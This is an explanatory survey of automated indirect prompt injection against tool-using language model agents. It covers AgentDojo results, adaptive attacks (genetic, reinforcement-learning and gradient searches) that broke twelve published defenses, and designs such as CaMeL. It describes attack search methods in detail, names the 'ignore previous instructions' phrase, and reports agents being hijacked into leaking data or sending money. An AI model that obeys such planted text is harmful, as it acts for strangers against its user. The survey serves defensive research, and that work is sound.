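# Automated generation of context hijacking attacks against tool-using language model agents

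## How planted text can redirect a tool-using agent

Context hijacking redirects an AI agent to an attacker's task through text that the agent reads while it works. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as software that searches an inbox or makes a bank transfer, and reading what they return. Its context is everything the model reads before its next step: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the agent's earlier actions and the results of its tool calls. Some of this text comes from strangers, who can plant instructions for the agent in a web page, an email or a shared file. An agent that obeys such an instruction acts for the stranger with the user's access and in the user's name. Researchers call the planted text an injection. The most studied form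 is indirect prompt injection, in which the text sits in outside content that the agent itself fetches.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea under the name "indirect prompt injection". It showed that an attacker can leave instructions in data that the model is likely to retrieve, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and on code-completion engines and their own test applications.

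A person can write an injection, but a program can also write one, try it on an agent and improve it. Developers run such programs against their own agents before release to find weaknesses and collect training material. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this automated red-teaming, or testing by attack, as common practice in industry.

### One run of an agent

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox. One of the emails has hidden instructions to send the last month of internal messages to an outside address.

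He and colleagues have a notation for such runs that is short enough to follow whole. The run begins with the system prompt $s$ and the user task $t_u$. The model reads these and produces an action $a_1$, which consists of some text (reasoning or a reply) and a set of tool calls. Here there is one call, to the tool that reads the inbox. The software around the model executes the call and returns an observation $o_1$, the text of the emails. It then adds the action and the observation to the context, so that at step $t$ the model reads

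$$H_t = (s,\ t_u,\ a_{1:t-1},\ o_{1:t-1}),$$

that is, the system prompt, the user task, and every action and observation so far. The loop goes on until the model produces an action with no tool calls in it. In an undisturbed run this happens at the second step: the model writes its summary and stops.

In the attacked run, the software returns a slightly different observation, $o'_1$, with the hidden text among the ordinary emails. If the attack works, the model's second action is to call the tool that sends mail. Both tools work correctly, since the reading tool returns the inbox and the sending tool sends what the model specifies. The injection also remains in every later context of the same run, so an agent that ignores it at step two can still act on it at step five. Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

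### Why the model might obey

Before a language model processes the system prompt, the user's request and the emails, software joins them into one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. A chat template, specific to each model, puts special markers where one kind of message ends and another begins. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) stress in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers distinguish the developer's instructions from a stranger's email. The same machinery inside the model then processes the whole sequence. In its *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, treats this as the latest case of an old security problem, in which systems fail to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

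Developers train models to respect the markers, so that an agent treats a tool result as information and never as a command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well this training works. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, on the model's internal activations to tell which markers surrounded a given token. Since the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the differences caused by the markers.

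They then applied the probes to text whose style didn't match its markers. When a passage inside tool markers sounded like a user's request, the probes mostly classified it as user text and gave the correct role, tool output, a probability of less than 20%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where the probes showed the least role confusion and 70% where they showed the most.

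That last result is a correlation, and wording that sounds like a user may also help an attack by being clearer or more forceful. Still, the result fits well with the model receiving its input as a flat token sequence, since an attacker cannot forge the markers but fully controls the style of the planted text.

Ye and colleagues also distinguish two reasons an agent may resist an injection. The agent may register the text as tool output, in which case the phrasing is irrelevant, or the request may resemble attacks from its training, in which case a new phrasing may get through. This distinction matters for any test of an agent because a single failed attack looks the same in both cases.

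### The attacker is someone other than the user

Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking use overlapping techniques and are often confused, but they differ in who the attacker is. Jailbreaking means persuading a model to produce content its developer has prohibited. The user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful, so the model can defend itself by refusing, whereas in an injection attack the user's request is legitimate. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (December 2023) makes the related point that ordinary users bear the harm of injection, for instance when their private information leaks.

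Refusal therefore solves only half of the problem. He and colleagues check whether the agent carried out the injection task, meaning what the attacker wanted, and whether it carried out the user task. An agent that stops at the first suspicious email does neither, so anyone able to send an email can keep it from doing the user's work. A good agent has to ignore the injection and still use the honest text around it, which may well be in the same email.

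Adversarial training aims to make a model ignore injections and finish the user's task. The developer collects injections, places them in simulated tool results and adjusts the model's weights until it does so. One method records the model's actions on clean data and trains it to take the same actions when the data contain an injection. Another uses reinforcement learning to reward runs that complete the user's task but not the injected one. If the developer gives each run only a single score, the score does not identify the step that went wrong. A known side effect is that the model can learn to abandon the task whenever anything looks odd.

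Several early defenses of this type used templates or hand-designed injections as training data. Covering a wider range of attacks takes thousands of examples, more than people can reasonably write, which accounts for much of the demand for automatic attackers.

### The attacker's problem as a search

Hofer and colleagues state the attacker's problem as an optimization:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; P_{\theta}\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}},\, x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

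Here $x_{\text{fixed}}$ is the part of the context that the attacker cannot change: the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions. The injection is $x_{\text{adv}}$. The function $C$ inserts the injection where the attacker can place text, such as the body of an email, and assembles the full context. The attacker wants the model to produce the output $y^{*}$, for example a call that forwards the messages, and $P_{\theta}$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ does so after reading that context. The "arg max" selects the injection that makes this probability as high as possible, and the star on the left marks that injection.

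An injection of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{150}$ possible forms, which is too many to test them all. Practical methods differ mainly in how they choose which ones to try.

The formula is also a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is to make the agent take an action. Many outputs besides $y^{*}$ would get the messages forwarded. A model may also output text saying that it will forward the messages, then call the tool with the wrong address.

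A more ambitious attacker looks for a single injection that works in many situations. Hofer and colleagues write this task-universal version as a sum over $k$ training cases, each with its own fixed context and its own desired output:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_{\theta}\big(y^{*(i)} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)},\, x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

The same string could work for both a calendar and a bank account. The context already contains the names of the tools, the format for calling them and much of the data the agent uses, so the injection only has to steer the model toward them. Hofer and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of why some attacks carry over from one task to another.

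### What the attacker may know

The search method depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can directly compute $P_{\theta}$ and its gradient, which indicates what changes to the injection would raise $P_{\theta}$. Anyone has this access if the weights are downloadable. With black-box access, the attacker sees only responses and has to judge from them how close an attempt came to succeeding, often using a second language model as the judge. Most commercial agents allow only black-box access.

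Attackers also differ in how much they know about the task. A single-task attacker knows the user's exact request and the surrounding data, down to file names and addresses, while a task-universal attacker knows only the type of work, such as handling email. Hofer and colleagues assume that both know how the agent is built, including its prompt templates and tools. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

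Detailed knowledge of the victim can add little to an attack's success. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o with an injection that could address the model by name and claim to come from the user by name. It succeeded in 45.8% of cases with neither name and 47.7% with both names correct. A wrong user name cut success to 23.2% and a wrong model name cut it to 23.7%, so an attacker who was unsure of the names did better to leave them out.

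The last difference is how the attacker uses the knowledge. A static attack uses injections written in advance and does not adjust them to the target. Researchers call almost any other attack "adaptive", and He and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A defense-adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defense in place. An iterative-adaptive attacker queries the target repeatedly and revises the injection after each result. One attacker can do both. Laboratory tests of iterative attacks often give the attacker advantages that a real one would lack. Anthropic notes that its own tests allow optimization directly on the test scenarios and many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually does not know the target deployment and risks detection with every attempt.

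### AgentDojo

Much of the research on these attacks uses AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It contains four simulated workplaces, each with working tools and invented but plausible data.

| Domain | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
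| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The first version's 629 security cases come from pairing each user task with every injection task in the same domain. In one case, the user might ask how many appointments there are today, while the attacker wants a security code sent to an outside address. A user task can take up to 18 tool calls.

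AgentDojo's data contain placeholders (injection points) where a stranger's text could realistically appear, such as the body of an email or a web page. It also stores a correct sequence of tool calls for every user task, which ensures that the injection is somewhere the agent will look. Injections near the end of a tool's response were the most successful against GPT-4o, with an average success rate of up to 70%.

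AgentDojo uses a short program to decide whether an attack succeeded. The program inspects the state of the simulated workplace after the run, for example to see whether an email was sent or money was transferred, and ignores what the agent says about it. A similar program checks the user task by comparing the state before and after and, where the user asked a question, by checking the answer. Debenedetti and colleagues considered using a language model as the judge, which is easier to extend to new tasks, but decided against it because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

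Under yes-or-no scoring, partial success counts as failure. One Travel injection task requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. It succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-4o, though the agent often did one of the two. An attack that leaked the user's data but didn't book the hotel would count as a failure, even though it harmed the user.

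### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's injection task. This rate is hard to interpret without benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, because an agent that cannot complete any task would have an attack success rate of zero. In the first AgentDojo tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues did not find this very surprising, because weaker models often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task.

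Utility under attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes with an injection present, so an agent that merely gives up scores low. Debenedetti and colleagues use a stricter definition in AgentDojo than He and colleagues, who require only that the agent complete the user's task. AgentDojo counts a run only if the agent also avoids the attacker's side effects.

Attackers can also try again. Success within N attempts is the share of cases in which at least one of N tries works, and it can be far higher than the rate per attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 250 fail is $0.99^{250}$, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is

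$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 0.92.$$

An agent that resists 99% of attacks would then almost certainly fall to a patient attacker.

Real attempts are not independent in this way, however, and the error can be large. CAISI ran five injection tasks 25 times each against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average success rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% within 25, whereas independent attempts would have brought it to practically 100%. The gap arises because some attacks succeed nearly every time and others hardly ever do. If one case in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, the success rate is 1% for one attempt and still 1% within 250. Whenever cases differ, putting their average into the formula overstates the result.

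Anthropic's figures from September 2026 show the same clustering at much lower success rates. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. Against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on, five of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If success were equally likely in every scenario, the chance of all five falling in one would be about 1 in 38,000. Across 40 coding scenarios, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, also with reasoning on. Spread evenly, that rate would have produced at least one success in about 18 scenarios, but only 7 had any.

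The rate per attempt is therefore a poor measure of how many situations are dangerous, so it is worth asking for both numbers. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An iterative-adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the fiftieth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first, and a formula based on the first few attempts will not predict that improvement.

### The first attacks were written by hand

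AgentDojo's original attacks used almost no search. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four hand-written messages: the "ignore previous instructions" formula, which goes back to a 2022 post by Riley Goodside about GPT-3; the wording from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark; a bare to-do note; and their own "important message", which told the agent to do the injected task before the original one. The "important message" clearly worked best. Even a very crude form of adaptation, picking the most effective of the four for each case, raised success by another 10%.

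They did not regard the four attacks as a lasting test. They wrote that existing injections were generic and took no account of the model under attack, and that it is extremely easy to build a defense against any particular attack. One defense they tried, repeating the user's request after every tool call, worked reasonably well against their message, but they expected it to fail against an injection that told the agent to disregard later instructions. In an early comparison from January 2025, CAISI found that attacks its staff and the UK AI Security Institute had developed specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

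## Fixed attack lists and adaptive attackers: twelve defenses retested

People who propose a defense usually test it against injections that others have already published. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested twelve defenses using attackers that could adapt to each one. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the twelve defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. As the title suggests, in practice the defender commits to a design first, and the attacker then has time to study it.

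### Two earlier tests

This argument predates October. In January 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, found that repeating an attack raised its chances of success and that attacks written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded far more often than existing ones. To avoid fitting the attacks to the test cases, the red team wrote them using a random subset of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks and measured success on tasks it had held back. The same attacks also worked in the Travel, Slack and Banking environments, which the red team had not designed them for.

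Two months later, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses on 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, using two small agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. They assumed the attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defense. Against most defenses they used a form of GCG, a gradient method that swaps tokens in a string to make a chosen output more likely. The attacks succeeded against every defense in more than half of the cases. Plain injections had succeeded only 9% of the time against the Llama agent with no defense, so the optimized attacks succeeded over five times as often against the same agent with defenses.

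They also ran the gradient search without adapting it to the defense, which helps explain the result. The search achieved little through computing effort alone and did much better when it targeted the defense. One of the eight defenses paraphrases incoming text before the agent reads it. Against the Llama agent, strings optimized without regard to the paraphraser succeeded in 8% of cases, compared with 54% for strings optimized against it. For a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, the success rates were 22% and 61%.

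Zhan and colleagues acknowledge limits to their test. Few real attackers have the weights of a commercial agent, and the study did not cover combinations of defenses. The search also optimized only the agent's first action after reading the injection. Against the defended Vicuna agent, attacks that needed one harmful call succeeded 90% of the time on average, while attacks that had to collect data and then send it succeeded 68% of the time.

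### One loop, four attackers

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks of this kind as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose: write one or more candidate injections.
2. Score: run them against the defended system and grade the result.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use them to change how the next candidates come about, and start again.

A test with a fixed list stops after the second step. The study used four versions of the full loop and chose the ones most likely to work against each defense.

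The gradient attack was again GCG, which the researchers used against only one defense. Gradients describe the effect of small, continuous changes, but an attacker has to replace whole tokens, and a slight change of wording can alter a model's behavior unpredictably. The researchers found gradient methods unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on text.

In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacker model writes an injection, reads the target's response and its score, and tries again for five rounds. After 32 sessions on each case, a training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to favor attempts that scored well. The researchers also gave the attacker the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. Against the Data Sentinel defense, the attacker scored poorly until midway through training, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them.

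The scoring can go wrong in this version. Against StruQ, a defense that trains a model to separate instructions from data, the attacker had to make the model output a fixed phrase. It found that a language model is likely to echo a string repeated many times. Attacks that used this repetition scored high without revealing anything about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported successes by hand to rule out such cases.

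Most of the results on agents come from the third version, a genetic search. A genetic algorithm holds a pool of candidates, makes altered copies of some and keeps the best. Here a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, makes the alterations. At each step it receives some of the best injections so far and some random earlier ones, along with their scores and a record of how the agent responded. It then writes eight new injections. The program places each one in the agent's context and runs the agent, and a separate critic model grades the outcome from 1 to 10.

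The grade guides the search. If the score recorded only success or failure, nearly all early attempts would score the same, and the search would be little better than random guessing. To keep one early success from crowding out the other candidates, the program sorts them into a grid by their length and their difference from the others, keeps only the best one in each cell, and maintains several separate pools. The limit was 800 queries per scenario, though most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. The researchers also tried a simpler algorithm with a single pool and doubt that the exact choice of algorithm matters much.

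In the fourth version, the attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each participant wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text.

### Knowing the defense and learning from failure

An attacker can adapt by using knowledge of the defense or by learning from the result of each attempt, and papers label these two kinds of adaptation inconsistently. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows every technical detail of the defense, but calls the attack static if the attacker writes it in advance and never queries the target. *RATION* (2026) classes such an attack, a single prompt tailored by hand to its defense, as adaptive. "Static" success rates from different papers may therefore reflect attackers with very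 different knowledge of the defense.

| Attack | Knows the defense | Revises after each result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's "important message" | No | No |
| Hand-tailored prompt in *RATION* | Yes | No |
| Contest participants in Nasr and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning in Nasr and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient search in Zhan and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

*The Attacker Moves Second* separates the two effects in one comparison, using MELON, one of the twelve defenses. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the tool results. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the tool results rather than the user, so MELON flags it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, AgentDojo's fixed message succeeded against MELON in 23% of cases. Genetic search succeeded in 76% without any information about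 MELON, and in 95% with full details from its paper and code.

Iteration accounted for most of the gain here, whereas in the paraphrasing test by Zhan and colleagues most of it came from targeting the defense. The kind of attack probably explains the difference. Gradient methods tend to produce gibberish that depends on exact tokens, so paraphrasing destroys it. A language model writes ordinary prose, which survives rewording and needs less tailoring to the defense. The contest also supports this explanation, since nobody told the participants which model they faced or whether it had a defense.

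### Results on the agent tasks

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defenses on AgentDojo, using 80 scenarios from the Workspace, Slack and Travel domains. They left out Banking because they considered it less realistic. Each cell in the table below gives two attack success rates in percent, the first for AgentDojo's fixed "important message" and the second for genetic search.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
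|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |
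| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 |

**Prompting.** Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with delimiters and tells the model which to follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The study's main finding for these two defenses is that search raised attack success to above 95%, from as low as 1% under fixed attacks. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting gave little protection even against the fixed message, lowering its success only from 30% to 28%.

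Successful injections often presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's. Repeating the user's request does not help against this tactic, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness. The GPT-5 Mini results fit that conclusion less well, since search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defense and in 47% with Spotlighting. Single runs of the search vary considerably, but 28 points over 80 scenarios is a large gap to attribute to chance. The "above 95%" figure does not hold for this model with either prompting defense.

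**Training.** In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, also called Meta-SecAlign, to ignore injections. Each training example pairs an ordinary request with some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. The researchers insert an unrelated question into the data, which the model receives under a separate role for untrusted text. Training then makes the model more likely to answer the real request and less likely to answer the inserted question.

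SecAlign, an earlier version of the method, always put the inserted question at the end. The model learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent's context, that instruction can be the user's own request, and the model completed only 6% of AgentDojo's user tasks. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the insertions at the beginning and trains on the original model's own answers. In tests by Chen and colleagues, benign utility on AgentDojo rose from 60% to 85%, and the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

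Against genetic search, the attack success rate was 96%. Training raised the median number of queries in a successful search to 37, from 14 for the original Llama model. Chen and colleagues accept that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. In their own test with gradient search, on tasks without tools, training had reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 47%.

Nasr and colleagues see a parallel with image classifiers. Training classifiers on attacks prepared in advance gave protection that soon failed, while optimizing new attacks during training gave some lasting robustness. Meta-SecAlign was likewise trained on simple, fixed insertions.

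Four of the defenses are detectors, separate models that flag injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, search succeeded in 94% of scenarios against PromptGuard, 90% against both Protect AI and Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI reduced it to 39% as well, Model Armor to 59%, and PromptGuard to 72%. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

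The remaining four defenses were tested on other benchmarks. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker made the model produce the chosen phrase in every case. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a trial prompt and treats the input as safe if the model can still repeat the key. The attacker evaded this check and made the model perform a different classification task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. In the two jailbreak tests, the attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

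The researchers say these percentages are not comparable from one defense to another, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. The attacks had different goals, such as making a model print a phrase or making an agent send an email.

### A crowd against one search run

The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues take this as a reason to keep using human attackers, but they also explain why the comparison is uneven.

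The 100% counts a scenario as broken if anybody broke it. Suppose 100 people attempt a scenario and each has a 5% chance. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994.$$

Attackers can therefore have a near-perfect record as a group even if most of them fail. In the contest, the success rate per submission was often tiny. Only two or three submissions in a thousand worked against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching.

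The search, by contrast, ran only once per scenario, without restarts. If each fresh run had a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, three runs per scenario would break 97% of them. Scenarios differ in difficulty, so the real gain would be smaller, but the researchers expect restarts to help considerably.

Comparing the search with individuals gives a closer result. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one did better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and two did worse. Even in this comparison, participants spent more time on some scenarios than on others. The prizes also rewarded short injections, which the search was not set up to favor.

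The contest is a poor measure of the defenses for similar reasons. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 44% of the time with Spotlighting and 29% of the time without it. Different people, with different amounts of practice, may have worked on the two challenges, so Spotlighting may not have made the model weaker.

A later contest, run by Gray Swan, supports the general finding about human attackers. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but success rates differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to transfer to the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

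### Budgets and everyday risk

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break within a day offers no real security. By that standard, a successful attack shows that a defense is insecure, but a failed attack is inconclusive because a better attacker might have succeeded. The 47% attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting is therefore a lower bound. The researchers believe a larger budget would push it much higher, though they did not test this.

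A newer study shows how misleading a failed attack can be. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used eight teams of two AI agents to write injections. The agents shared notes and lists of their best attempts, and together they could query the target up to 320 times per scenario. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios over the first 150 queries, so a developer testing with only that attacker would have seen a perfect score. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 queries and in 66% over the full 320.

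Attacks also succeeded more often when the attackers could reuse strategies from earlier scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, the target resisted in 35% of scenarios if the attackers started each one with no stored strategies, but in 5% if they could add each successful strategy to a shared collection.

High success rates in such tests can also exaggerate the danger to an ordinary user. The genetic search worked on one exact user request at a time and saw how the agent responded. In the detector tests, it also saw the detector's confidence. Real attackers usually lack these advantages and can make fewer attempts. But the search often needed few queries, with a median of 13 on Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense. An attacker can also pay for access to the same agent and test attacks privately, as long as those attacks also work in the victim's situation. The attacks that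 CAISI tested on unseen tasks and environments did work there.

The goal of the attack also matters. Kurakin and colleagues used attacks that asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading when the user wanted to book tutoring. They wanted to measure whether a model follows planted instructions, separately from whether it recognizes harm. A model that fails this test might still refuse to send money to a stranger, although an attacker might be able to combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful result.

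They also ran a smaller test on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used, where the goals are openly malicious. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's additional protections switched on, their attackers succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 queries. A year earlier, attacks on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro had succeeded in half of these scenarios within 13 queries. The comparison is not a clean measure of progress because the attackers and protections were different, but it does suggest that the 2025 success rates no longer describe current products on these tasks.

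Some defense developers now use the stricter kind of test. *AttriGuard* (2026), for example, reports results against a genetic search that has a description of the defense and 200 evaluations per case. Most of the runs in *The Attacker Moves Second* stopped improving within 200 evaluations.

### Restricting what untrusted data can trigger

All twelve defenses rely on some model to resist or recognize an injection. One reply to the study is that a system need not rely on a model for this. Edoardo Debenedetti, the lead author of AgentDojo, published one such system, CaMeL, with colleagues in 2025. It limits what untrusted text can cause, even if the text completely misleads a model. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or similar designs because the attack could not succeed in most of their scenarios.

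*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. If a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the first model reads only this request and writes a short program to fetch the page, extract the account number, and send the money. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. At the extraction step, it gives the page to the second model, which can return a value but cannot call tools. The interpreter tags the value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these tags against a security policy before any sensitive tool call.

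Text on the page can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program before the page was fetched. The text can still make the second model return the wrong account number, and then only the policy check can keep the attacker from getting the money.

That check can also block legitimate work, since the user's honest request also needs an account number from an untrusted page. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's Banking tasks. With the policy checks on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But with GPT-5.2 as the model, it completed only 18 of 48 runs of the user tasks, compared with 32 of 48 when the checks were off. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that CaMeL's developers had reported a much smaller loss across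 AgentDojo as a whole, with 77% of tasks completed under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent.

Garby and colleagues also looked at why the attacks fail. In 97 of the 144 Banking pairs, the attacker needs a tool call or a file that the program for the user's task would never include. Fixing the program in advance generally stops these attacks. In the other 47 pairs, the program already contains what the attacker needs, and a high overall score is weak evidence of how well the system handles them.

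The approach is a poor fit for some tasks. In one Banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. With the policy checks off, the first model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, so the attacker could again control the agent's actions. In another task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a text file. If the attacker has replaced the file's contents, paying the attacker is what the user literally asked for. CaMeL's stated guarantees exclude this case.

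CaMeL's tag tracking also has gaps. Its interpreter can miss a dependency when a program changes a variable only under some condition. If the condition is false, the unchanged variable still reveals something about the condition, but it carries no tag to show this. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL restarts failed programs from outside the tag-tracking part of the system, so repeated failures could leak a secret one bit at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, inherits the first gap and describes how untrusted data may still determine which branch of an approved program runs.

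Little is known about how well such designs withstand a determined adaptive attacker. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the results reported for these designs come largely from fixed benchmarks, as did those for the twelve broken defenses. They ran a small test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. With an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written by hand with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. That attack followed a single template and was not revised after failures. A search that revised its attacks would face a different problem from the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*, because it would have to find a harmful action that the rules allow as well as persuade the model to take it.

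## Gradient search and language-model search on the same agent tasks

Nasr and colleagues used a gradient method against only one of the twelve defenses, so their results do not show which kind of search works better. Hofer and colleagues compared the two directly by running GCG, a gradient search, and TAP, a language-model search, on the same AgentDojo tasks. Both methods date from 2023 and come from jailbreaking research, so they had to be adapted to attack agents.

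### GCG: swapping one token at a time

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The method adds a string of tokens to a request that a chatbot would normally refuse, then adjusts the string until the chatbot is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A chatbot that begins by agreeing usually goes on to answer.

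The search tries to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log P_{\theta}(y^{*} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the full context, including the adversarial string, and $y^{*}$ is the opening the attacker wants. The loss falls as that opening becomes more probable. Each step has four parts:

1. At every position in the string, use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss if it stood there. List the most promising tokens.
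2. Pick a batch of single-token swaps at random from these lists.
3. Run the model on each altered string and compute its actual loss.
4. Keep the string with the lowest loss and start again.

The third part is necessary because the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was almost the same but considered only one position at each step. In tests by Zou and colleagues on the open model Vicuna, AutoPrompt made the model output the exact string they had chosen in 25% of cases, and GCG did so in 88%.

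### TAP: a tree of written attempts

TAP, or tree of attacks with pruning, needs only the target's responses. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) described it in *Tree of Attacks*. One round goes as follows:

1. An attacker model writes several variations of each surviving attempt (branching).
2. A judge model discards variations that have drifted away from the goal.
3. The program sends the rest to the target, and the judge scores each response from 1 to 10.
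4. The highest-scoring attempts go on to the next round, and the program drops the others (pruning).

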